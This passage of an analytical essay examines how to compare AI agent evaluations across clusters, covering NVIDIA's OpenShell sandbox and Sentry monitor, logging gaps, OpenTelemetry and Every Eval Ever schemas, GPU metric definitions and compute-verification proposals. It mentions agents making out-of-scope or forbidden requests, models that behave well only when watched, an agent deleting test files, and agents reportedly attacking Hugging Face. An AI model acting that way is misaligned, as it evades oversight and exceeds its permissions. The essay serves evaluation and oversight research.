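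The audit setting could help answer that. The evaluator could run the 500 tasks once with the rules enforced and once in audit mode. If the agent made 5 out-of-scope calls per 100 tasks under enforcement and only 2 in audit mode, the refusals probably provoked some of them. The audit run would have to use harmless copies of outside services, because the forbidden requests would go through. It would also be incomplete, because the setting applies only to destinations the rules already list, and OpenShell would presumably still refuse the rest.

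A monitor that only watches should disturb the agent less. NVIDIA describes Sentry as invisible to agents. Financiarul's *OpenAI nu a intrat în consorțiul Nvidia cu peste 100 de companii*, a Romanian report based on TechCrunch's coverage, explains that this could matter because some models claim to follow the rules when they know somebody is watching. Invisibility is useful for measurement, but it lasts only until Sentry blocks something. An evaluator could check whether Sentry affects the agent by running the same tasks with it on and off.

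### Opportunities, intentions and missing records

Two agents may also have different numbers of chances to break a rule, which can make their refusal counts misleading. Suppose the evaluator tests two agents on cluster A under identical rules, giving each 100 tasks. One has a web browser and makes 20 outbound requests per task, while the other has only a command line and makes 5. The supervisor refuses 12 of the first agent's 2,000 requests and 6 of the second agent's 500. The second agent has fewer refusals in total, but its refusal rate is 1.2%, compared with 0.6% for the first.

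I think the choice of rate depends on its purpose. The rate per task is better for estimating how many refusals to expect in a day's work, and the rate per request is better for judging how the agent uses the access it has. A shared rule set doesn't make agents with different tools comparable, because a rule about browsing has no effect on an agent without a browser. The evaluator would have to give both agents the same tools or publish both rates.

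A shared rule set doesn't let an evaluator determine an agent's intentions either. If the agent on B tries to download a file from a site that the rules don't list, it may be following the project's installation instructions or looking for a published solution to the task. The log entry would be the same in both cases, so the evaluator would need the text of the agent's trace to tell them apart, and many operators don't keep it.

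Sentry could supply more of this context because it inspects the messages between the agent and the model. HotHardware's *NVIDIA Rallies Over 100 Partners For Open Agent Safety Platform Launch* lists inspection of the agent's reasoning among Sentry's functions. But a count of "drift" would depend on the AI model used as the classifier. If A and B used different versions of it, the evaluator might be comparing the classifiers rather than A and B. Even with the same version, someone should read a sample of the flagged messages to find out how often the classifier was wrong.

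Some actions never reach the supervisor. An agent that deletes a test file inside its own sandbox, for example, makes no outbound request. OpenShell can make the file read-only, in which case the operating system would stop the deletion, but the logging documentation lists no event class for individual refused file operations. The file-system events it does list cover which restrictions the sandbox applied or skipped. An evaluator who relied on these logs would therefore learn much more about an agent's network use than about its file use.

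Records can also go missing. According to OpenShell's technical documentation, the program that writes the log files can drop events under heavy load, although NVIDIA claims in promotional material that no network call leaves the sandbox without being evaluated and recorded. A busier cluster could lose more records of refusals, which would make its model appear better behaved. OpenShell also starts a new log file each day and keeps only three in each format, so the operator would need to copy the records elsewhere during a long evaluation.

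### NVIDIA's claim about evaluation methods

In NVIDIA's press release for the launch, chief executive Jensen Huang claimed that the platform brings together industry, researchers and public bodies to "align on evaluation methods". The release includes this among its forward-looking statements, a legal category for expectations that may not come true. It names no test suite, measure of agent behaviour or result.

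The published log schema is the best support for the claim. It defines how allowed and refused requests are recorded, gives standard reasons for refusals, and uses a format that other companies' security tools can read. OpenShell's default rules could also be a starting point for a common test policy, though NVIDIA expects each team to customise them. But evaluators would still have to decide which tasks to run, how to count repeated refusals, and what rate should cause concern.

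IT-Online has since reported, without describing any tests, that NVIDIA is working with model developers on using OpenShell for "advanced model research". The platform also supports the Open Secure AI Alliance, which NVIDIA started and the Linux Foundation governs. One of the alliance's projects is the Shared AI Findings Exchange. Sharing findings could help evaluators agree on what to look for, but NVIDIA doesn't present the exchange as a test of models in its announcement.

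Ashley (2026), in *OpenShell Redraws the Agent Control Plane*, found a similar gap in March, when NVIDIA first released OpenShell. It already had telemetry interfaces, but NVIDIA didn't feature them prominently, and he advised watching for better ones. (His employer, Futurum, also advises technology companies.) The detailed logging documentation partly addresses this, but "align on evaluation methods" still describes an aim.

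### Who joined and who was absent

NVIDIA listed more than 100 organisations working with the platform, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Cisco, Hugging Face, JPMorganChase, Salesforce and SpaceXAI. Their roles vary a lot. Anthropic connected its service for running Claude agents to OpenShell and BlueField, SpaceXAI uses the platform for its Cursor coding agents and Grok models, and SAP contributes engineering work to OpenShell. The press release mentions no promise by any of them to publish logs or use common rules, so the size of the list is weak evidence of how many clusters an evaluator could compare.

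Reports differ on which companies were absent. HotHardware named AMD, Google, Intel, OpenAI and Meta. Financiarul named OpenAI, Amazon, Google and Apple, and counted Intel as a supporter. The disagreement over Intel may come from the press release, which says only that OpenShell can be extended to Intel's platforms.

OpenAI is absent, but its spokesperson told TechCrunch that it supports NVIDIA's work, and the two companies are cooperating on agent security, including OpenShell. OpenAI is also building its own safeguards.

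Anthropic's involvement was new. *NVIDIA Rallies Major Tech Giants For Open Secure AI Alliance* (Sweezy, 2026) reported in July that Anthropic and OpenAI had stayed out of the alliance. By the end of September the platform's list included Anthropic, though working with the platform does not mean joining the alliance.

The October announcement mentions more of the missing companies. It states that agents from OpenAI, Google and Meta can run on OpenShell, and that the architecture can run on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds. This does not mean that those companies have joined. Ashley noted in March that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, could run in OpenShell without modification, but OpenAI was still absent from the public list six months later.

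Compatibility may be enough to compare A and B, since the two operators can install OpenShell themselves. Membership matters more for a model that only its developer can run. An evaluator who wanted hook records from OpenAI's internal tests would need OpenAI to use OpenShell in them or produce equivalent records from its own system.

### Objections to the platform

Mother Jones argues that NVIDIA is in effect presenting the platform as an alternative to regulation. It cites Huang's view that AI safety is an "engineering problem" that the industry can largely handle without government, and it doubts that AI companies can police themselves. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia launches Open Agent Safety Platform to restrain rogue AI agents* (2026) explains Huang's view in more detail. He thinks better engineering is the solution because he sees safety as an infrastructure problem with concrete physical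 parameters.

Huang has a good case when the question is whether an agent can cross a boundary, because engineers can build a stronger boundary and test it. But where the boundary should be is not an engineering question, and Hardwareluxx points out that each operator's rules determine what an agent may do. If regulators or customers began to judge operators by their refusal rates, operators could improve their figures most easily by permitting more. I think this is a strong reason for someone other than the operator to set the rules for a comparison.

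The Free Press Journal's *'People Need To Have Confidence In AI'* accepts the engineering logic but adds that "containment is not alignment". A model that keeps trying and failing to reach forbidden systems still has the tendency to try. This makes the log of blocked attempts more valuable to an evaluator, because a cluster that blocked every attempt without recording any would look perfectly safe.

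Critics also object that the strongest monitoring works only on one vendor's hardware. Financiarul describes Sentry as proprietary, and HotHardware reports that it is available only on NVIDIA's servers. Hardwareluxx adds that NVIDIA supplies both the machines that run the agents and the machine that monitors them. Ashley worries that if OpenShell becomes the standard place to run agents, NVIDIA will control the governance boundary around its competitors' models.

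NVIDIA replies that organisations can adopt the parts separately. OpenShell is open source and can be extended to other companies' chips, and Infosecurity Magazine describes Sentry as optional. Ashley also thinks the permissive licence is a real counterweight, since another group could develop its own version if NVIDIA neglected the project. I find this reply convincing for OpenShell but not for Sentry. An evaluator who wanted attested records from a monitor outside the server could get them from Sentry on a cluster with BlueField hardware, but not on one without it.

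NVIDIA's purchase of Hugging Face for $12.9 billion in September 2026 raises a different concern, because Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, has endorsed NVIDIA's new platform. In July, OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and other files. Delangue, who had just sold the company to NVIDIA, wrote that the platform would have caught the agents before Hugging Face did if OpenAI had been using it. He reasonably advised people to treat this with caution, and added that much more transparency was needed.

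The purchase could also affect comparisons. Our two operators may well have downloaded their open-weight model from Hugging Face. NVIDIA could then own the site that supplied the weights, sell the chips that ran them and maintain the software that recorded the agent's actions. The Next Web reported in September 2026 that NVIDIA had promised to leave Hugging Face open. Keeping that promise would preserve access, but NVIDIA would still have a conflict of interest in any dispute over whether the weights, the chips or the software caused an odd result.

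### Open Policy Agent as an alternative

Operators can use policy hooks other than NVIDIA's. Open Policy Agent (OPA) is an open-source rule engine that predates current AI agents and can work with many kinds of software. A program sends OPA a structured description of a request, OPA evaluates it against written rules, and the program acts on the result. OpenShell uses OPA to evaluate network requests, according to NVIDIA's developer guide, and NVIDIA (2026) reports that Sentry's gateway also checks agents' requests against OPA rules.

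Cluster B could therefore have its own hook, built around OPA, the same rule engine as A's. This would reduce B's dependence on NVIDIA, and the operators could share much of their rule logic. However, OPA only makes the decision, so B's engineers would have to build the sandbox, make sure requests pass through the hook, and choose what to send to OPA and what to log.

Those choices affect the counts. In one of NVIDIA's sample logs, the program curl fetches a single page from GitHub, and OpenShell writes two "allowed" entries, one for opening the connection and one for the request. A hook on cluster B that logged only connections would write one. If an agent did the same thing on both clusters, opening one permitted connection and then sending ten forbidden requests over it, A's log could show ten refusals and B's none.

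## The case for vendor-neutral standards, and whether the same field means the same thing

Two hooks can produce different counts of the same actions because their developers have no shared definition of what one log entry represents. An open standard could prevent this by publicly defining each field, and any vendor could produce those fields. An evaluator could then read records from NVIDIA GPUs, AMD GPUs and Google's TPUs with a single program. No chip maker could change a definition on its own, and a university with old chips could produce the fields itself without waiting for vendor support.

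Parts of such a specification exist. OpenTelemetry defines records of calls to models, the EvalEval Coalition, a research group, defines records of evaluation results, and a certification programme for Kubernetes has rules about accelerator readings. Of the three, only the EvalEval Coalition designed its format for evaluation.

### The record of a model call

OpenTelemetry set up its generative AI group in April 2024 to trace calls to models, and according to Greptime (2026), a database company, the group has since added agents, tool calls and quality evaluation. The basic record is still the span for one model call. Here is an invented example from task 212 on cluster B, with field names from OpenTelemetry's conventions:

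| Field | Value | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| `gen_ai.operation.name` | chat | Required |
| `gen_ai.provider.name` | openai | Required |
| `gen_ai.request.model` | example-70b | Required if available |
| `gen_ai.response.model` | example-70b | Recommended |
| `gen_ai.request.temperature` | 0.2 | Recommended |
| `gen_ai.usage.input_tokens` | 9,000 | Recommended |
| `gen_ai.usage.cache_read.input_tokens` | 8,000 | Recommended |
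| `gen_ai.usage.output_tokens` | 412 | Recommended |
| `gen_ai.response.finish_reasons` | stop | Recommended |
| `gen_ai.output.messages` | (empty) | Opt-in |

The provider looks wrong, because cluster B runs an open-weight model on its own machines. But vLLM accepts requests in the same format as OpenAI's service, so B's engineers might call it through OpenAI's client library, and the recording software might take the provider's name from the library. The conventions allow this. Under them, the software should record the provider to the best of its knowledge, and the value "may differ from the actual model provider". An evaluator who sorted records by provider would group B's with OpenAI's and would have to check the model name and server address to correct the mistake.

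A careful definition helps make the token counts comparable. The server had already processed 8,000 of the 9,000 input tokens in an earlier step and cached the results. Some providers report cached tokens separately, so without a rule, cluster A might record 9,000 input tokens and B only 1,000 for the same prompt. OpenTelemetry specifies that the total should include cached tokens, and that the recording software should add up the parts if the provider doesn't.

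The last row is empty because the operator has to opt in to recording the model's text. If both operators opt in, the conventions give the messages a fixed structure and order, so an evaluator can compare the two conversations step by step. But the recording software may let users filter or shorten the messages. If an answer in B's trace ends mid-sentence, the evaluator should check the reason the answer ended before concluding that the model stopped there.

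The fields for a model call do not include the type of chip, the version of the serving engine or the numerical precision of the weights. The evaluator would need to get these from a configuration record, such as a CycloneDX inventory for the engine.

OpenTelemetry also has an event for an evaluation result, which Greptime dates to version 1.38. The operator can attach the event to the span that the result describes. Task 212 took twelve model calls, and its pass or fail result applies to the whole run, so both operators should attach the event to the span for the run. If B's operator attached it to the last model call, the evaluator's program might not find B's result where it found A's.

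### Several versions of a draft

OpenTelemetry's generative AI conventions are unfinished. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, reports that OpenTelemetry moved them to their own repository in June 2026 so they could develop separately from its other conventions. As of 21 August, they still had the status "Development" there and had no official release. The old page, OpenTelemetry's *Generative AI semantic conventions*, now contains only a notice of the move. An index of the new repository listed 123 open issues in late May, which suggests a lot of activity but also many unsettled questions.

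An evaluator would notice this first in the field names. Version 1.37 replaced `gen_ai.system` with `gen_ai.provider.name`, according to Greptime. But OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative AI systems* tells developers whose software follows version 1.36 or earlier to keep the old names as the default and offer the new ones as a setting. This is sensible for operators, whose dashboards would otherwise break after an update, but it means that A and B can both follow the instructions and produce different records. If the agents made 6,000 model calls on each cluster, a program that searched for `gen_ai.provider.name` might find 6,000 on A and none on B.

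A translation table can completely fix a renamed field. The *Migration Guide* for one Python package provides one for the changes its developers made to follow OpenTelemetry's names. An evaluator would have to maintain a similar table for every package in use, at least until OpenTelemetry publishes a stable version.

### Formats for evaluation results

A model-call span describes one step, but evaluators usually want to compare complete runs, so evaluation harnesses keep their own logs. Inspect, the open-source harness from the UK AI Security Institute, tests a model on a dataset of tasks and scores its answers, and its log can hold the messages and score for each task. If both operators used the same version of Inspect, they would get logs in the same format.

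*Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) found 31 reporting formats in a collection of results covering 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks. It also cites two reported scores for LLaMA 65B, an older open-weight model from Meta, on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The scores were 63.7 and 48.8, under different evaluation harnesses.

Every Eval Ever proposes a schema of the same name, which the EvalEval Coalition launched in February 2026. Each record covers one run and identifies the evaluator, whether the evaluator is independent of the model's developer, the model, the settings, and the meaning of each score, including whether a higher number is better. An optional second file holds the prompt, answer and score for every task, along with the agent's tool calls. Converters translate logs from three widely used harnesses, Inspect, HELM and lm-evaluation-harness.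 According to one converted record in EvalEval Coalition's *Every Eval Ever Datastore*, Arcadia Impact, an independent party, used Inspect 0.3.87 to test a Grok 2 model on GAIA, a set of tasks for AI assistants. The model scored 3.8%.

The task-by-task file would help our two operators most. Cluster A solved 310 tasks and B solved 290, but those totals don't show which tasks differed. If B failed 20 tasks that A solved and matched A on the rest, the evaluator would look for a fault that those 20 tasks share, such as a memory limit. If B failed 120 tasks that A solved and solved 100 that A failed, chance would be a much better explanation.

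Batzner and colleagues reran three models on fourteen HELM benchmarks and compared each score with the official one. On one benchmark, the two runs had no examples in common, although both followed the same recipe, because a change in the data-processing software had reordered the rows. On another, the official answers from the Pythia models were empty and scored zero, while the rerun's answers contained text and scored slightly more. On a third, about 92% of the scores matched, and they attribute the differences to random sampling. This is good evidence that a common format helps people find differences, but Batzner and colleagues add that it isn't always enough to identify the cause when details of the serving set-up are missing.

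Those details are usually missing. The schema has a field for the inference platform (the service that ran the model), but it is blank or marked unknown in 98% of the rows. Even when every format counts equally, so that one very large source can't dominate, evaluators supplied the platform only 27% of the time and the temperature 23%. Many of the results come from papers and leaderboards that never published this information. The schema is designed to accept partial records because stricter rules would exclude most existing results.

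It also does not yet support tests in which one model delegates work to others. When a reviewer asked about these in the EvalEval Coalition's *Review summary*, the reply was that support would come in a later, more modular version. The collection also sits on Hugging Face, which NVIDIA bought in September. A format that aims to be independent of chip makers would be safer with a second copy elsewhere, although owning the site would not give NVIDIA control of the schema, because the schema is open and anyone can copy it and its public data.

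Red Hat's EvalHub lets an organisation start evaluations in several harnesses and gather the results in one place. A shared launcher like this could send A and B identical settings before the run, which is more reliable than asking the operators to describe their settings afterwards. The comparison would still depend on each cluster serving the model in the same way.

### What a Kubernetes certificate covers

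None of these formats defines readings from the chips. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), which hosts Kubernetes, covers those readings in its AI conformance programme. The programme certifies Kubernetes platforms, the packaged versions of Kubernetes that companies sell or host. Cloud Native Now's *CNCF Nearly Doubles Certified Kubernetes AI Platforms, Adds Agentic Workflow Validation* (2026) reports that the number of certified platforms grew from 18 to 31 between November and March. The programme aims for portability, meaning that an AI application that works on one certified platform should also work on another. This is a weaker goal than comparability, because an application can work on two platforms and still get different scores.

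As of late 2025, according to RKE2's *CNCF AI Conformance*, a platform must be able to run at least one tool that publishes detailed accelerator metrics, including utilisation and memory use for each accelerator, at a standard, machine-readable address. Rafay's *Why CNCF Kubernetes AI Conformance Matters* (2026) adds that the address should align with emerging standards such as OpenTelemetry, and that the platform must be able to collect metrics from serving engines in the format of the widely used monitoring system Prometheus.

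The rule covers how to get the readings but not their names or definitions. RKE2 and k0s, two Kubernetes platforms, both met it by installing NVIDIA's DCGM exporter, a program that publishes readings from DCGM. As evidence, k0s' *Kubernetes AI conformance* gives a successful query for `DCGM_FI_DEV_GPU_UTIL`, NVIDIA's name for GPU utilisation, on a server with one NVIDIA T4. Microsoft (2025) gives the same field as an example for its Azure service. A platform with AMD chips could presumably pass with AMD's field names. Cluster A and cluster B could therefore both run on certified platforms and have no accelerator field in common.

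A certificate also provides limited assurance. According to CNCF's *Kubernetes AI Conformance*, a vendor fills in a checklist and links to public evidence, which CNCF reviews. In spring 2026 this was still a self-assessment, with automated tests planned for later that year. Each certificate lasts one year and covers a product in a particular configuration, not every cluster a customer builds with it, so B's operator could turn off the metrics tool on a certified platform.

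Kubernetes had a good reason to leave the definitions to vendors. Its built-in GPU metrics used to cover only NVIDIA GPUs, and *KEP-1867*, the proposal to remove them, described their utilisation figures as "often unreliable and very coarse". Kubernetes (2020) turned the metrics off by default, welcomed the change as vendor-neutral, and told users who wanted better readings to install NVIDIA's exporter. This put every chip maker on the same footing and gave the work to the people who knew the hardware, but it also let each maker decide what its own numbers meant.

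### Three quantities called utilisation

It is easier to give a field a vendor-neutral name than to agree on what it measures. TrueWatch's *OpenLIT OTel GPU Collector* documents an OpenTelemetry-based collector that reports `hw.gpu.utilization`, but utilisation has several sensible definitions. If a program keeps 10 of a chip's 100 compute units constantly busy at half their maximum speed, utilisation could be 100% (the share of time the chip is running something), 10% (the share of units in use) or 5% (the share of possible arithmetic being done). Two clusters doing identical work could therefore appear on a dashboard as 100% and 5% utilised.

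NVIDIA's usual figure is of the first kind. It gives the share of a short period in which at least one program was running on the GPU, however little of the GPU the program used. The field list in Splunk's *Configure the Prometheus receiver to collect NVIDIA GPU metrics* does not explain this, since its entry for NVIDIA's field gives only "GPU utilization" and the unit, percent. NVIDIA's separate counters for the activity of the GPU's compute units, called streaming multiprocessors or SMs, are closer to the second kind. Lei and colleagues collected these alongside separate figures for memory and for tensor cores.

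The name "tensor core" is particularly confusing because NVIDIA and Google use it for different things. In an NVIDIA GPU, a Tensor Core is a small circuit for multiplying matrices, and each SM contains several. In Google's TPUs, a TensorCore is a much larger unit that contains matrix circuits as well as circuits for other arithmetic. AMD calls its matrix circuits Matrix Cores. A reading of 40% "tensor-core activity" would therefore refer to a different part of the chip on an NVIDIA cluster than on a TPU cluster. Better wording could prevent the confusion, but it couldn't make the two readings equivalent, because the companies divide up their chips differently.

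An evaluator rarely needs utilisation figures to be equivalent across chips. To find out whether cluster B's hardware slowed the model enough to make it fail some tasks, an evaluator can learn more from the delay of each answer in seconds than from any utilisation figure, and a second is the same length on every chip. Utilisation can then help B's engineers find the cause of a delay.

### Missing, slow and stale readings

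Even a well-defined counter doesn't help if the chip can't supply it. Some types of GPU in the cluster that Lei and colleagues studied lacked certain counters, which affected the search for GPUs that were loaded but idle. The researchers looked for periods of at least five seconds in which every activity signal stayed below 5% and every communication signal below 1 gigabyte per second, leaving out any signal that a type of GPU lacked.

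That was a reasonable way to use the available data, but it can apply different tests to two GPUs under the same label. Suppose a GPU computes nothing for ten seconds while it receives data over NVLink at 20 gigabytes per second. If the tool can read the GPU's NVLink counter, the rule classes the GPU as active. If it can't, the rule may class the GPU as idle. A blank could also mean that the GPU has no NVLink. A common format should therefore distinguish between a reading of zero, a part that doesn't exist, and a part that the tool can't read.

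Power draw is a poor substitute for the missing counters, because the loaded but idle GPUs still used a lot of power. One L40S drew about 110 watts while idle and dropped to about 35 watts only after the program ended.

The rate of readings also varies. Lei and colleagues took one every second. Darzi, Pareja and Bharadwaj (2025), in *Host-Side Telemetry for Performance Diagnosis in Cloud and HPC GPU Infrastructure*, read the GPUs in a single server ten times a second and the rest of the server 100 times a second. Balamurugan and Bush (2026), in *OmniPilot*, used a Harvard cluster where DCGM took a reading every 60 seconds, so the fastest GPU readings were 600 times as frequent as the slowest.

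These were three separate studies, but using two sampling rates within one cluster could mislead its operator in the same way. Suppose all of B's servers overheat and slow down for five seconds every ten minutes. A server that takes a reading every second will record every episode, while one that takes a reading every minute will catch about one in twelve. The operator might conclude that the first server has worse cooling, when the two differ only in how often they take readings.

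Averages can also be out of date by the time anyone uses them. When Balamurugan and Bush averaged over a whole job, including the container's start-up, when the GPU had little to do, SM activity was 21% and power was 132 watts. When they averaged over only the period in which the model was answering requests, activity was 51% and power was 189 watts. If A's operator used one period and B's used the other, their activity figures would differ by a factor of more than two for the same job on the same chip. Balamurugan and Bush dealt with this by limiting the age of each reading and giving stale readings less weight. They also found that 60-second readings were too coarse to predict GPU activity, with typical errors of 96% to 100%, so they excluded activity from the system's decisions.

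Two further results suggest that the Kubernetes rule's core set, utilisation and memory use, is too narrow to explain a difference between clusters. Darzi and colleagues disturbed a server with four A100 GPUs, for example by flooding its network connection or overloading its processor. A method that relied mainly on GPU readings identified the cause in 62.8% of cases, while their own method, which added readings from the rest of the server, identified it in 84.7%. The experiment used one server, an artificial workload and 68 trials, so the exact percentages may not hold elsewhere. But the reason for the gap applies to other servers too, because GPU counters can't directly show a fault in a disk or a network card.

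Balamurugan and Bush collected records of 500,000 jobs from the Slurm scheduler, hoping to predict how fast models would run across the whole cluster. They couldn't, because the records showed how each job had used a GPU but not what workload it had run. Accelerator metrics would have the same gap even if they were perfectly standardised.

### Tokens of different lengths

The same software field can also have different units. Families of models use different tokenisers, the software that splits text into tokens. Clusters A and B run the same model, so the same prompt should produce the same token count on both. But when an evaluator compares two models with different tokenisers, `gen_ai.usage.output_tokens` is in different units for each.

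Some figures that Batzner and colleagues published for another purpose show how large the effect can be. They looked at perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts a text, for which lower is better. If the model's total loss on the text is *L*, its perplexity is

e^(*L*/*N*)

where *N* is the length of the text. One evaluation script counted the length in tokens and another counted it in words, and both called the result perplexity. For Llama-2-7B, the first gave 5.47 and the second 8.79. For OPT-6.7B, they gave 10.86 and 12.29. Somebody who took Llama's figure from the second script and OPT's from the first would think that the two models were much closer than they are.

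Dividing the logarithm of the word-based figure by the logarithm of the token-based figure gives the number of tokens per word, because the total loss was identical under both scripts. The result is about 1.28 for Llama-2 and 1.05 for OPT, so Llama-2 needed about a fifth more tokens for the same text.

This affects any setting or measure expressed in tokens. With a limit of 1,000 tokens per answer, OPT could write about 950 words of similar text and Llama-2 about 780. If both models reached the limit, more of Llama-2's answers would be cut off, even though the configuration records matched. Llama-2's energy per token would also look misleadingly low, because it uses more tokens for the same text. A fairer test would set the limit in words or bytes, or set it high enough that neither model reaches it.

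### What versions and mapping rules can repair

Supporters of open standards can reply that these are reasons to write better standards. Every record could include the schema version its producer followed, and public mapping rules could convert old records into new ones. This works well when the versions differ only in naming or arithmetic. A rule can rename `gen_ai.system`, add cached tokens to a total, or convert perplexity per token into perplexity per word if the record includes both the token and word counts.

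Versions also help people discard records they shouldn't compare. Each row in Balamurugan and Bush's database carries a schema version and a fingerprint of the software that ran the model, so their system can retire old measurements after an upgrade. Every Eval Ever kept both of the conflicting MMLU scores for LLaMA 65B, along with the information that explains them. Once the project has accepted a record, contributors can't overwrite it and must publish a visible correction instead.

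No conversion rule can restore information that the cluster never recorded. A reading taken once a minute doesn't show what happened in the 59 seconds before the next one. A GPU that was running something 100% of the time might have been doing 5% of its possible arithmetic or 90%, so nobody can convert the first measure into the second. The evaluator can only ask both operators to measure again, using the same definition and sampling rate.

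Another problem with open standards is that people can leave fields empty. A standard that many organisations have to accept tends to have few compulsory fields, which is why OpenTelemetry requires only two for every model call and Every Eval Ever accepts records with most of the settings missing. A chip vendor that writes its own recipe can fix every version number. An evaluator could get much of the same benefit by publishing a stricter profile of an open standard that keeps the field names but makes temperature, engine version and precision compulsory for any result the evaluator accepts.

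A complete record can still be false, as a declared entry in NVIDIA's inventory can be. Every Eval Ever's automatic checks confirm that a submission has the required fields and the right data types, so a record that gave the wrong numerical precision would pass. To catch the error, somebody would have to inspect cluster B or run a test there.

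## The case for a public measurement body, and whether its data could be trusted

Cluster B's operator could run such a test, but an evaluator may not want to rely on a company's report about its own cluster. A public measurement body would have no chips to sell or model to promote. It could define the readings, collect them from many clusters and publish them for anyone to check.

Two proposals from 2026 describe records that such a body could use. The records are meant to show how much computing power goes into building more capable AI, in case companies or governments agree to limit it. Comparing how models behave would again be a secondary use.

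### An observatory for public clusters

The first proposal is an Open Compute Verification Observatory, a public archive of measurements from AI workloads. Publicly funded clusters would publish their device counters and label each run as training (building a model), inference (using a model to produce answers) or computing unrelated to AI. Outside researchers would use the archive to develop ways of telling the three apart, and the best methods might eventually become a standard.

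The labels are hard to get. Leading AI companies have huge clusters but probably wouldn't publish what they ran on them. Independent researchers can label their own runs but have few GPUs. Public projects that train open models have enough GPUs and a reason to share their data. The proposal is therefore to begin with Alps, a Swiss cluster with more than 10,000 NVIDIA GH200 GPUs. Swiss researchers use it to develop Apertus, a model with public weights and training data, so publishing its power readings would reveal little. The author also hopes that the United States and China would both accept Switzerland as neutral ground.

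Device counters would be only the first layer. Later layers could include network monitoring, measurements of power and electromagnetic emissions, attestation and cryptographic proofs. This follows the layered approach of Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), who examined how states could check compliance with an AI agreement. One of their examples is a rule that developers may deploy a powerful model widely only after someone has evaluated its risks. Power readings alone could not enforce that rule, because someone would also have to confirm that the deployed model was the one that passed.

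Others working on AI policy want something similar. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues call for faster development of verification technology that parties who distrust each other could use. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* argues that the lack of a shared vision is one thing holding the field back. A common archive could help, since researchers could at least test their methods on the same data.

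### What Galmon had that GPU clusters lack

The Observatory is modelled on Galmon, a volunteer network that monitors Europe's Galileo navigation satellites. In July 2019 the whole Galileo system went down for about a week, and officials said almost nothing about what was happening. Within roughly two months, Bert Hubert and a group of volunteers built a network of receivers that reconstructs the satellites' clocks and orbits and publicly flags anything unusual.

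Galmon's volunteers didn't need the operator's cooperation. Galileo must broadcast its signal to be of any use, and the European Union publishes the signal's format, so anyone with a receiver can interpret it. GPU readings normally stay inside the data centre, and some operators don't record them at all. The Observatory acknowledges this and adds that nobody was trying to fool the volunteers with a false signal, whereas an AI company subject to a limit might have a reason to mislead its auditors.

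The author also describes GPU readings as completely inaccessible from outside today, which is a little too strong. Help Net Security's *High-severity NVIDIA vulnerability lets unauthenticated attackers crash GPU monitoring* (2026) reports that researchers at the security company Lava found more than 2,000 servers whose GPU readings anyone on the internet could see. The servers reported over 12,000 GPUs and belonged to nearly 300 organisations. The exposure was accidental, and the readings revealed what hardware the organisations had and how heavily they used it. Most would presumably block public access once they knew, so an observatory would have to ask operators to publish data and decide with them how much detail was safe.

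### Disclosing what companies do with their chips

The second proposal, from *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), would start with each AI company logging every workload and the GPU-hours it used (one GPU-hour is one GPU running for one hour). An entry for a research job would list its owner, the type of chip, the time window, and the code and datasets. For inference, the entry would also list the model and the number of tokens, and would include the transcript unless the company had promised the customer not to keep the data.

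The company would then add up the GPU-hours and sort them by purpose, using both AI and human classification. In one example disclosure, 64% of computing power goes to research on more capable AI, 4% to other research, 19% to serving customers and 4% to classifiers that watch for misuse. Another 2% both serves customers and produces training data, and the remaining 7% is idle. Dean and Larsen imagine a disclosure like this every two weeks, with an outside auditor verifying each one.

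To add up the hours, the company has to convert hours on different chips into a common unit, and the total can depend heavily on the conversion. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian news report, describes an index from the research organisation Epoch AI that estimates how many agent requests a chip can serve at once. On this index, one NVIDIA GB300 is worth eight of the older H200s, but its advantage is much smaller in peak 8-bit arithmetic, a common measure of raw speed.

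Suppose a company uses 1,000 H200s for research and 1,000 GB300s to serve customers. If each GB300 counts as eight H200s, research takes 11% of the company's computing power. If it counts as 2.5, an invented figure for a measure based on raw speed, research takes 29%. The company could therefore cut its reported research share from 29% to 11% by changing the ratio alone. The figure of eight is itself an estimate of potential performance. When Epoch AI checked its performance model against a real AI model, Kimi K3, the GB300 reached only about half the predicted throughput. Dean and Larsen would have companies publish their conversion ratios, which would reveal the assumption, but readers would also need the GPU-hours for each type of chip to recalculate the share.

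Dean and Larsen argue that this basic version isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown in AI development. They think additional measures could limit the error to about 6%, even when companies have strong reasons to cheat. They would also put the disclosures in documents that carry penalties for false reporting, first the safety frameworks that companies publish under California's SB 53 and later financial filings. This seems sensible, because executives who are liable for a figure have a reason to check it before publishing it.

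The totals would be useless for comparing the models on our two clusters, since both operators could report that they used 19% of their computing power to serve customers while their models answered very differently. The internal log would be much more useful, because its entries for the 500 tasks would list the model, the chips, the token counts and often the text. But only the auditor, not the public, would see those entries, and the name of the model would still be the company's own claim.

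### What device counters can reveal

The Observatory would start with counters partly because they can already distinguish training from inference. During training, after the model processes some text, the program must also calculate how to adjust each weight, which takes about twice as much computation as processing the text. Training therefore uses roughly three times as much energy as inference for the same number of tokens.

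Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, tested whether this difference shows up in ordinary readings. They recorded nine counters once a second: power, temperature, two clock speeds, two utilisation figures, memory in use, and data traffic to and from the rest of the server. They collected 1,404 runs on nine models of NVIDIA GPU, from laptop chips to the B200. Of these, 867 were training, 352 were inference and 185 were other work, such as scientific simulation, video processing and cryptocurrency mining. They trained a classifier on features of the readings, such as average power and how regularly it rose and fell.

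The classifier was right about 98.2% of the 30-second windows it judged. This figure seems to mix honest and disguised work, because it covers 1,396 of the 1,404 runs, and 421 of the 1,404 were training runs that Rahman and Tajdari had deliberately disguised. The Observatory proposal nevertheless presents it as the accuracy when an operator acts in good faith, and Rahman and Tajdari also call it a baseline without disguised workloads in their results section. For undisguised workloads alone, they report an average accuracy of 97.6% on kinds of work the classifier had never seen. When an operator disguises training, accuracy can fall to between 43% and 87% on the hardest unfamiliar cases.

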